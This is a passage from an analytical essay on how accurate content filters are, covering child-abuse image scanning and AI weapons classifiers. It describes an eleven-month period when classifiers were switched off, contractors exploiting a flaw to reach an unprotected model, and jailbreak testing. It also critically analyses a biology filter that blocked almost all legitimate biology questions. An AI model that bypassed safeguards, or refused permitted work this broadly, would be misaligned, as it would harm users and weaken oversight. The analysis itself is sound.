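The larger difference is in follow-up. When the NHS calls a woman back, she and the NHS soon find out whether she has cancer. If her mammogram was wrongly clear, a later diagnosis will usually reveal the mistake. When an AI company refuses a request, nobody observes what the person would have done with the answer. Harmless and harmful users alike may give up or turn to a competitor without learning whether the company would, on reflection, call the refusal a mistake. If the filter lets a harmful request through, any damage usually happens elsewhere and months later, if it happens at all, and may leave no trace that leads back to the conversation.

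For some harms, a second check can settle whether a filter was right. An expert can tell, for example, whether an answer contains working instructions for a nerve agent. When harm depends on intent, a second classifier or a human reviewer often sees only the same words as the first classifier, and so lacks the same evidence about what the user intends. In those cases the filter has the same problem as polygraph screening, which flags many people but has no follow-up test like a biopsy to show which flags are correct. The filter's mistakes are usually less serious, because a false alarm tends to deny a user one answer, while a failed polygraph could put an employee's career at risk.

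AI companies can at least test their filters more easily than hospitals can test their screening. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to add 100 test cases to a clinic's workload without disturbing its work. An AI company can run a new filter on live traffic without acting on its decisions, compare them with the old filter's, and plant thousands of test prompts in a day. The test doesn't cause any real user to be refused.

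## Child sexual abuse images: matching known files and classifying new ones

Child sexual abuse images come closer than any other harm to being definable by content alone. In most countries, possessing or sharing such an image is a crime whatever the purpose, with narrow exceptions for people such as police officers. Filtering therefore doesn't depend on the user's intent, which removes most of the limit on accuracy that filters for virology or chemistry face. Operators also have the follow-up test that polygraph examiners lacked, because a trained reviewer can usually tell whether an image was flagged correctly. The difficulty of filtering depends mainly on whether the image has already been identified.

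### Recognising a picture and judging a new one

To find known images, an operator converts every upload into a hash, a string of digits that works as a fingerprint, and checks whether it is on a list. The list holds the hashes of pictures that analysts at a police force or hotline have confirmed show abuse. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, so changing one pixel defeats it. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also finds copies that someone has cropped, resized or put through a colour filter, but neither kind can detect a picture that nobody has listed.

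A classifier learns from labelled pictures what abuse images tend to have in common, then estimates how likely a new picture is to be one. It can find material that no investigator has seen, including pictures of a child who is still in danger. But the classification depends on how old somebody looks and whether the picture is sexual, and people disagree about both. A classifier may give a high score to a photograph of a toddler in the bath, whereas a hash system won't flag the photograph unless it matches a listed file.

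The error rates differ enormously. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which reviews scanning by messaging and email services, puts PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or 2.7 per million. At the tested rate, it would expect about one false match every five years. Nearly every Microsoft flag should therefore be right, even though abuse files are almost as rare here as harmful requests were in the invented narrow case, where 99.8% of flags were wrong.

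Classifiers are much less precise at that prevalence. The Commission cites the child-safety organisation Thorn's claim that its classifier can reach 99% precision, and equates this with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The two figures are compatible only if at least 9% of the files in the test were abuse images. If new abuse images were as common in Microsoft's traffic as the known ones it finds, a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise about 9.6 million false alarms a year and find at most 26,000 images, a precision below 0.3%. An operator can raise the threshold, scan only the riskier parts of a service, or have people check flagged files before reporting anyone, as Google did with possible new material in 2023.

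Hash matching also makes mistakes more often in use than PhotoDNA's tested rate of 1 in 50 billion. In 2024, Google's reviewers could not confirm 10 of the 1,834 items (0.54%) that its hash system had flagged in the EU. At PhotoDNA's tested rate, ten chance matches would require about 500 billion uploads, so it is more likely that someone had wrongly listed a picture as abuse material or that reviewers disagreed about it.

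A list of known material can contain wrong entries, as happened with a list of web links compiled by the German federal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA). *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA urged a hosting company to remove two videos as child pornography. One showed the composer Hans Zimmer at work, and the other was a song by a Spanish opera singer. The police had automatically collected links from criminal platforms and passed them on without checking the videos. They withdrew the notice four days later, after the company and a journalist had objected.

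### What two AI companies reported in 2026

American companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes them to police forces around the world. Anthropic compares hashes of uploaded images with databases of known material and also runs classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), the company sent NCMEC 15,079 reports between January and June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from the classifier for new material. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254.

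Hash matching therefore produced 84% of the reports and the classifier 13%. These percentages don't show that most abuse images on the service are old, because a company that sets a high classifier threshold to avoid accusing innocent people will report few new images, however many its users upload.

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is over eight times Anthropic's total, and up from 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025. Neither company publishes the number of files it scanned alongside these figures, so nobody can turn them into rates. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which company has more offenders among its users or finds a larger share of them. According to OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting*, several reports may concern the same user or picture, and the count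 includes follow-up reports.

Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. Anthropic's total for the second half of 2025 was 5,005 "pieces of content", whereas its 2026 total was 15,079 reports. The increase may reflect more users, better detection or the change of unit.

### How many reports are useless to the police

*Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025), a press release from Germany's interior ministry, the Bundesministerium des Innern, reports that the BKA received 205,728 tips from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law, leaving 48% that were not. Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026) reports that the proportion had hardly changed by June 2026, when the BKA was still receiving more than 500 tips a day.

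NCMEC's tips include suspected grooming and pictures found by classifiers as well as hash matches, and a picture that is illegal in the United States may be legal in Germany, so 48% is not the error rate of hash matching. The ministry does not say how many of the irrelevant tips fall into each group. Other published figures measure different things. All those in the table are for 2024, and all except the German one come from the European Commission.

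| Who counted | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm |
| Yubo, a social app for young people | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming or new abuse material on which moderators took no action |
| Meta | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items acted on |
| German federal police | 48% | NCMEC tips that were not relevant under German criminal law |

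Meta's figure looks the best, but it includes only mistakes that users successfully appealed. If a user was too embarrassed to appeal a wrong decision, or did not know how, that decision is counted as correct, which is a form of verification bias.

Most other countries provide even less information. Ireland counted 13,334 reports in 2024 without stating how many were relevant. Danish police opened 2,097 cases in a year when they received 10,918 reports, but one case can cover several reports, so the other four fifths of the reports were not all useless. Belgium's total fell from 11,910 to 4,284 in the year it began counting only reports that police could act on, but NCMEC also sent it over a third fewer reports that year.

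A precision of 52% is high by the standards of older screening programmes. It is twice that of Swedish mammography and close to the level Axelsson wanted for intrusion alarms. But a false alarm can do more harm here, because in the half of the German tips that were irrelevant, people's private pictures may have been copied to a foreign clearinghouse and the police.

### A duty to report and no penalty for reporting too much

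American law encourages companies to report when they are unsure. Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires an online provider to tell NCMEC about apparent child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. The law has no matching fine for an honest but mistaken report, and a neighbouring section protects providers from most lawsuits over their reports.

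Under the cost rule, such a lopsided penalty justifies a very low reporting threshold. Suppose an unnecessary report costs a small company $20 in staff time, and a missing one would bring the full $600,000 fine. The company should then report any picture with more than a 1 in 30,000 chance of being illegal. The real incentive is weaker, because a company that honestly judged a picture to be lawful has not wilfully ignored the law. Still, reporting a doubtful picture saves the company trouble and leaves the police and the user to deal with the consequences. In 2023 Swedish police ran a national operation to clear low-priority NCMEC reports, some dating from 2018. No published figure shows how many reports companies make only out of legal caution.

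The same section does not require companies to search for abuse material, but they must report whatever they recognise, so a company that never looks has little to report. End-to-end encryption also reduces reports, because it prevents the provider from reading messages. Reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, and NCMEC attributes part of a wider fall in reports to encryption.

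### Whether companies should scan at all

Supporters of scanning argue that every new copy of an abuse image harms the child again, and that an uploaded image may be the only clue that leads police to a child who is still being abused. Members of the German parliament noted in a written question that a considerable part of police detection already relies on tips from NCMEC. The European Commission concludes that voluntary scanning has helped identify thousands of children and remove millions of images and videos.

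The figures behind the first of those claims are weak. EU countries listed 22,473 identified children for 2024, but 19,344 of them were in Germany, whose statistics include cases with no connection to the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, and found 6 from about 18,000. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, argues in *Chat control evaluation report* that the Commission failed to link scanning to convictions. He is right that the data do not establish the link. The Commission accepts that the data are "insufficient" to settle whether the scanning is proportionate, but argues that a count of rescued children would be the wrong test because each case of abuse does so much harm.

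Opponents have two objections, which apply to different kinds of scanning. One is that innocent people will be accused of a terrible crime. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, makes this objection most strongly about grooming detection in *Fact checking of top 9 claims on CSA Regulation* (2023), because the software has to interpret a conversation and may need its history. Yubo's 13% figure supports the concern. The objection is much weaker for hash matching, especially when a person checks each match before anyone reports it.

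The other objection is about privacy, and better accuracy cannot answer it. Even a scanner that never makes a mistake has to process everybody's pictures to find a few illegal ones. Defenders reply that a hash system reveals nothing about pictures that do not match. This is a fair description of the technology, but users still have to trust whoever compiles the list of hashes, because the same software could search for any other picture.

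EU privacy law forbids providers to monitor messages without users' consent, but a temporary exemption from 2021 allowed them to scan for abuse material. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted against extending it. On 9 July the Parliament backed a narrower version, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Later that month the member states adopted a scheme that runs until 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

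The BKA had warned that tips would drop drastically if the exemption lapsed, but by June it could find no concrete link between the lapse and the small decline it saw. Meister concludes that the exemption was unnecessary. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue scanning on other legal grounds, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if they stopped.

### Pictures and texts near the edge

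Family and medical photographs are the best-known source of false accusations. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account, as the New York Times reported in 2022. No list of known images would have contained those photographs, so only a classifier could have flagged them. Human review does not fully solve the problem, because the photographs did not show the medical appointment that made them innocent.

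Pictures that teenagers take of themselves raise a different problem, because they may be illegal even when nobody meant any harm. German police identified 34,819 suspects over child abuse images in 2025, and 15,161 of them were themselves children or adolescents, according to *Zahlen und Fakten* (2026) by UBSKM, the country's commissioner on child sexual abuse. Many had filmed themselves or forwarded something to friends without thinking. A filter that flags such a picture has classified it correctly, but a police investigation may do the child in it more harm than good.

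Lists of known files work less well against AI-generated images, because anyone with the right software can keep producing new files that match no hash on the list. NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before. It is also less clear which of these images are illegal. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, found over 20,000 AI-generated images posted in one month on a forum for abusers, of which just over 3,000 showed criminal abuse. The European Commission warns that police may spend time searching for a child who does not exist while a real child waits for help. But some synthetic images are altered photographs of real children, so investigators cannot ignore them all.

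Written fiction overlaps most with lawful material. American federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, so a story falls outside it, although obscenity law may still apply. German law can also cover writing. An AI company that blocks sexual stories about children is therefore often enforcing its own rule, and it has to distinguish them from a survivor's memoir, a therapist's case notes or a serious novel about abuse. OpenAI's reports to NCMEC include requests for abuse material as well as uploads, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. A reviewer judging a typed request has to work out what the user was asking for, and may have no picture to check.

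## Chemical and biological weapons: a filter with a tight target

To filter weapons requests, an operator has to describe the forbidden content in words and train a classifier to recognise it. A list of fingerprints, like the ones investigators keep for abuse images, wouldn't work because people can phrase the same request in endless ways. The best-documented example of such a classifier is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company introduced in early 2025 and rebuilt a year later. They block very few requests, partly because Anthropic defined the forbidden content narrowly and partly because almost nobody asks for it. Because such requests are so rare, it is also hard to measure how many of them the classifiers catch.

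### Written rules and invented examples

The "constitution" is a plain-language document that sets out which kinds of content the filter should allow and which it should block. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that Claude, the company's AI model, should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

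Anthropic worried mainly that a model might significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. It compared that help with what the same people could get from a search engine or a textbook. This comparison keeps the filter's target small, because general science adds little to what a textbook offers and the filter can let it through. A novice also needs a complete and proven method, and instructions for a known weapon contain details that few harmless users ask for.

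Real examples of such requests are too rare to train on, so Anthropic has Claude generate them. Claude uses the constitution to write prompts and answers for every class of content, allowed and forbidden. Anthropic then translates them into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from this material and from a set of harmless questions that a contractor supplied. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new examples. But the classifiers learn from a model's imitations of weapon-seekers and chemists, and real ones may write differently.

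Anthropic tested the 2025 system on a random sample of 5,000 live conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The system also needed 23.7% more computing power than the unprotected model. An earlier prototype had resisted jailbreaks about as well, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power.

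### A million exchanges in two stages

The 2026 system starts with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers instead of the text. As Claude writes an answer, it computes large sets of these numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

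Scoring an answer token by token creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of raising one, about 0.1% of 1,000-token answers would do so, which is twice the refusal rate of the finished system. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word has little effect. To handle answers that begin harmlessly and turn harmful later, they also give most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, and little to the opening. Each training label covers a whole exchange, so without this weighting, training would also raise the probe's scores on the harmless opening.

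When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the question and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%, and refuses if the result is too high.

In December 2025 the researchers ran this system on a month of live traffic without letting it block anything. Out of every million exchanges, the probe cleared about 945,000 and sent the other 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage. The second stage cleared about 54,500 of those and marked 500 (0.05% of the total) for refusal.

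On its own, the probe would work badly as a filter because it would refuse one exchange in 18. As a first stage, it sends those exchanges to a second check instead of refusing them. Suppose one exchange in a million is harmful and both stages catch every harmful one. The odds that an exchange is harmful rise from one in a million to about 1 in 55,000 if the probe flags it, and to about 1 in 500 if the second stage flags it too. The probe multiplies the odds by 18 and the second stage by about 110. A stage that missed some harmful requests would multiply them by less.

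As in medicine, a second test helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked a set of jailbreak attempts. The probe's ranking matched a text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' rankings matched each other. The probe seems to detect signs of harm that the text classifiers miss.

The table compares the final system with three others that the same team ran on live traffic.

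| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals per million live requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 730 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 380 |
| Two stages, starting with a small language model | 28 | 360 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 500 |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving comes from sending only one exchange in 18 to the compute-intensive classifier, and a newer version of that classifier also uses less compute. In the third system, the small language model read everything and used about 77% of the compute, which is why replacing it with a probe saved so much. Anthropic puts the final system's extra compute at roughly 1% of what the main model uses.

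Much of the fall in refusals may come from sampling error and a different threshold. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the original 0.38% came from a small sample. The rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of live requests, at a threshold the researchers chose because it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The new system's rate is about a third lower than the rebuilt version's, and two of the other designs refused even less.

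In more than 1,700 hours of trying to break the new system, testers found no single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all eight target questions.

### What a refusal rate measures

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", while Cunningham and colleagues call it a refusal rate on production traffic, meaning everything users sent. These are different quantities, but they are nearly equal when harm is very rare. With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

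share of requests refused = rπ + f(1 − π)

If one request in a million is harmful, the first term can be at most 0.0001%, so the false-positive rate must lie between 0.0499% and 0.05%, whatever the recall. For the invented diffuse filter, by contrast, the first term is 1.6% and the second is 9.8%, so its refusal rate of 11.4% overstates its false-positive rate of 10%.

For the same reason, a narrow filter's refusal rate is almost useless for estimating its recall. Software that refused 500 requests per million at random would have the same refusal rate as Anthropic's system but would catch only one harmful request in 2,000. If an operator raised the threshold to reduce complaints, the refusal rate would fall, but the operator couldn't tell from it how many more harmful requests were getting through.

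The argument also depends on harm being rare, which must be measured separately because a refusal rate cannot establish it. If 400 of every 500 refusals had stopped real weapon-makers, the refusal rate would still be 0.05%, but the false-positive rate would be only 0.01%.

Working scientists probably have their requests refused more often than the average of 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

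### Eleven months without the filter

The best way to measure prevalence would be to let people use a model with no filter and then check everything they asked. Anthropic ended up doing this by accident, because its blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where paid contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. It disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no record of suspicious traffic reached a reviewer.

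After finding the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent and look for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The remaining 62 had no obvious explanation. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations contained potentially dual-use content.

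About 95% of the flags were therefore explained by who had sent the messages, which the text alone might not have revealed.

Even if all 62 unexplained transcripts had been harmful, the rate would be only one in 2.1 million exchanges. If none was, the true rate could still be above zero, since a large sample can miss a rare event. Under the rule of three, someone who checks n cases and finds nothing can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. (If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np reaches 3.) With 133 million exchanges, the limit is about 1 in 44 million.

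If either figure held for the public, nearly all of the live filter's refusals would be false alarms, so its refusal rate would be very close to its false-positive rate. At a prevalence of 1 in 2.1 million, a filter that refused 0.05% of requests would refuse about 1,070 harmless ones for every harmful one it received, and at 1 in 44 million, about 22,000.

There are good reasons not to apply the lower figure to the public. Nobody knows the reviewing model's recall. If it found only half of the harmful exchanges, the limit would double to 1 in 22 million, and if it found a tenth, the limit would be 1 in 4.4 million. The review also flagged only 1,197 transcripts, whereas the live filter, at a rate of 0.05%, would have refused about 66,000 of the 133 million exchanges. Such a strict threshold saves staff time but may miss well-disguised requests. The model also checked only what people typed,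 not the answers they received.

The units also differ, since the review counted transcripts and the 133 million are exchanges, many of which can belong to one transcript. If transcripts averaged five exchanges each, there would be about 27 million transcripts, and the 62 transcripts would be 1 in 430,000.

Counting people instead of exchanges weakens the result much further. The average contractor produced about 2,700 exchanges, and these were not independent, because someone with no interest in weapons in one exchange probably had none in the rest. With 50,000 people and no confirmed case, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 person in 17,000. On a service with 100 million users, that would still allow for about 6,000 people with harmful aims.

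Contractors also differ from the public. They were working for pay, often on set tasks, and someone planning an attack has little reason to do the research at work. But The Next Web reports that many of the outside companies that vetted contractors could not have screened out even unsophisticated attackers, and that Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have been hired, for example to do red-teaming. Their requests would have looked like part of the job. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, so even if all 30 were harmless, up to about 35 of the 378 could have been harmful by the same 95% standard.

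Misuse by the public does happen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But it describes selected cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often misuse occurs.

### Whether so many false alarms are worth it

At the lowest of these prevalence estimates, a filter that caught every harmful request would still turn away 22,000 harmless ones for each catch. If each of those refusals cost a user $10 in lost time, each catch would cost $220,000. The Risk Report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars, which implies that the event would cost tens of trillions. At $20 trillion per event, the filter would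 be worth running if more than about one in 90 million of the harmful requests it stopped would otherwise have led to such an event.

Almost anyone who takes the threat seriously would accept those odds, but the same calculation can justify far more refusals. Someone who thought that one harmful request in 1,000 would lead to a pandemic should accept two billion refusals for each harmful request caught. A filter that strict could block most questions about biology. The calculation depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody has measured, so it supports having a filter but is a poor guide to how wide the filter should be.

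A filter also has to be running. Cunningham and colleagues had warned that faults in the surrounding software can undo even a perfect classifier, and for eleven months Anthropic's blocking classifiers blocked nothing in contractor traffic. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Mythos Preview was accessible without its biological classifiers for about two weeks.

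Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the eleven-month gap raised the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the main concern. He writes that if somebody claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak. A published recall figure covers only traffic that reaches the classifier, so it cannot account for such failures.

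### Recall on difficult cases

OpenAI's monitor also has two stages. The first checks whether a conversation is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. This should miss few weapons requests, but it sends many harmless homework questions to the second stage, a model that reasons about whether the content breaks the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor's recall for biology is 94.8% overall, 87.7% when it checks prompts and 89.7% when it checks answers.

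Together, the two checks miss 5.2% of harmful conversations, where a conversation counts as caught if either check flags it. If the checks made independent mistakes, they would miss about 1.3%, so a harmful conversation that gets past one check is more likely to get past the other.

OpenAI made the test difficult on purpose, using borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators found, and synthetic examples, so recall on blatant requests is probably higher. OpenAI does not report precision with these figures, and precision on a test like this would not carry over to live traffic, because the testers decide how many harmful examples to include. The false-positive rate on ordinary biology questions would be more useful to report.

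Published tests of OpenAI's models cover both kinds of error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI tested the models without the monitor, so they had to rely on their training. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested them with safeguards in place. The table counts any safe response to a harmful request as a catch.

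| Test | Model | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 1.1% | 3.9 |
| OpenAI, severe requests | GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 2.2% | 4.9 |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% | 2.7 |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% | 2.6 |

Astra separates harmful from harmless requests better than Sol does in OpenAI's test, but only about as well as Sol in SecureBio's. In SecureBio's test, Astra catches more of the harmful requests but refuses nearly five times as many harmless ones, roughly as if OpenAI had only lowered Sol's threshold. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests measure different set-ups. SecureBio's requests may also be closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless, where any filter does worse. SecureBio has also noted that the answers a model does give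 vary in how risky they are.

Separation also shrinks when a filter has to cover a broader target. In the dual-use category of OpenAI's own test, Astra's responses were safe 97.0% of the time, which gives a separation of 3.9. Under the bell-curve model, a filter held to a false-positive rate of 0.05% would catch about 95% of harmful requests at a separation of 4.9, but only about 73% at 3.9. OpenAI's monitor already restricts some dual-use laboratory help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Anthropic went much further and blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5.

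## Biology research: what happened when the same filter was widened

The release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 was close to a controlled experiment in widening a filter. Anthropic feared the same harm as before, biological weapons, and extended its existing classifiers. But the biology classifier now had to catch dual-use research as well as help with known weapons, and far more innocent requests resemble dual-use research. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model was also more capable, and flagged users in Anthropic's own apps now got a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal.

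### Why Anthropic widened the target

Anthropic gave two reasons at launch. It had begun to worry about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, whereas the earlier filter was mainly a barrier to novices. Models had also become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It outperformed software built specially for proteins, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. Gene therapists use such viruses to carry genes into cells, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

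Experts already know the general science that the earlier filter let through. They want help planning experiments, analysing data or designing molecules, as do other working biologists.

Widening the classifier's scope also changed what counts as a mistake. Anthropic calls a flag a "false positive" when the content is outside that scope. Once dual-use research is in scope, flagging a vaccine researcher's harmless question about it and sending it to the weaker model counts as a correct detection. If one dual-use request in 10,000 came from somebody with harmful aims, a classifier that recognised dual-use research perfectly would still divert 9,999 honest requests for each harmful one.

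### Under 5% of sessions, but nearly every biology question

Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In the apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. The narrow weapons filter's refusal rate of 0.05% is measured per exchange, not per session, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

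Outside testers got very different results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their findings.

| Who measured | What they counted | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions on all subjects | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in an index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks that the model carries out by itself | About 35% |
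| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible because each tester used a different mix of subjects. If 3% of sessions involved biology and all of them triggered a fallback, biology would add only 3 percentage points to the overall rate. Someone choosing a model for a biology laboratory would learn almost nothing from the 5% figure.

Vals AI also measured how false alarms affected test scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a wrong answer. So on about 38% of the questions, Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then gave the right answer. The apps switch models automatically, so those flags made little difference to people using them. Developers who built Claude into their own software through the programming interface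 (API) got a plain refusal unless they had turned on the fallback.

Fallbacks hurt performance more in long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% when the safeguards diverted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the fallbacks lowered the pass rate.

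### The safety margin and the cost rule

A diagram by Anthropic divides content into four bands: clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use and clearly harmful. Anthropic wants the classifier to block the last two and, as a safety margin, part of the "very likely benign" band. At launch, that margin was so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology.

A carefully rewritten harmful request may score about the same as a student's question, so an operator must block some students' questions to catch it. How far to widen the filter depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to block a harmless one.

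Suppose one request in a million is harmful, and a miss is 100 million times as costly as a false alarm. The rule then says:

block when L > 1,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.01

L is the likelihood ratio of the request's text, or how much more typical the text is of harmful requests than of harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.01, the operator should block even a text that is 50 times more typical of harmless requests, since its L is 0.02. If blocking a harmless request were as bad as allowing a harmful one, the threshold would be a million.

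The subject of a request is evidence about whether it is harmful. Every request for help with a biological weapon is about biology, and perhaps 2% of harmless requests are. A request about biology therefore starts with a likelihood ratio of 1/0.02, or 50, which is 5,000 times the threshold. It should get through only if its details are at least 5,000 times more typical of harmless biology questions than of harmful ones. A question about a cholesterol test might qualify, but one about growing cells probably wouldn't. A request for a birthday poem has a likelihood ratio near zero and passes easily. On these assumptions, the rule blocks nearly all of biology and leaves most other subjects untouched, which is roughly what the testers found.

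The result depends on the figure of 100 million, which is invented. The next table varies that figure and keeps the other assumptions. It sets the separation between harmful and harmless biology questions at 2.1, the same as for the invented diffuse filter.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold for L | Harmless biology questions blocked | Harmful ones caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 8% | 76% |
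| 100,000 | 10 | 39% | 97% |
| 1 million | 1 | 79% | 99.8% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose that a fallback costs a harmless user $1 in worse help and that a pandemic costs $20 trillion. A ratio of 100 million is then right if one missed request in 200,000 would lead to a pandemic, and a ratio of 10,000 is right if one in 2 billion would. Nobody has evidence to distinguish these probabilities, yet the first would justify blocking nearly all harmless biology questions and the second about a twelfth of them. An error in the prevalence matters just as much. If the prevalence is one in 44 million, the lowest estimate from Anthropic's review of contractor chats, the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.44.

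The cost of a false alarm is also uncertain. One dollar may be about right for a person who asks about cholesterol and gets a good answer from Opus. It is surely too low for a drug designer, since Anthropic reports that its own experts did parts of their drug design work about ten times faster with Mythos 5. If a false alarm costs such a user $1,000, the ratio drops from 100 million to 100,000, and the rule blocks 39% of harmless questions instead of 99.9%. The $1,000 figure still leaves out patients who might have benefited from getting a medicine sooner.

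When the filter catches a request and sends it to a weaker model, the benefit depends on how much worse that model is. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page from November 2026 reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein design test, and that Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. If the gap were that small throughout biology, sending a request to Opus would do little to hinder either an honest scientist or an attacker. One test can't show that the gap is that small, and Opus has safeguards of its own. But a company can argue that the weaker model is almost as good for its customers and far less useful to a weapons programme only if the two groups need different things from it.

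Anthropic's main defence of the launch was that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. That is a good argument where people outside biology are concerned, since they got the model sooner and lost little. It is a weaker defence of keeping the same filter months later.

### The August rewrite

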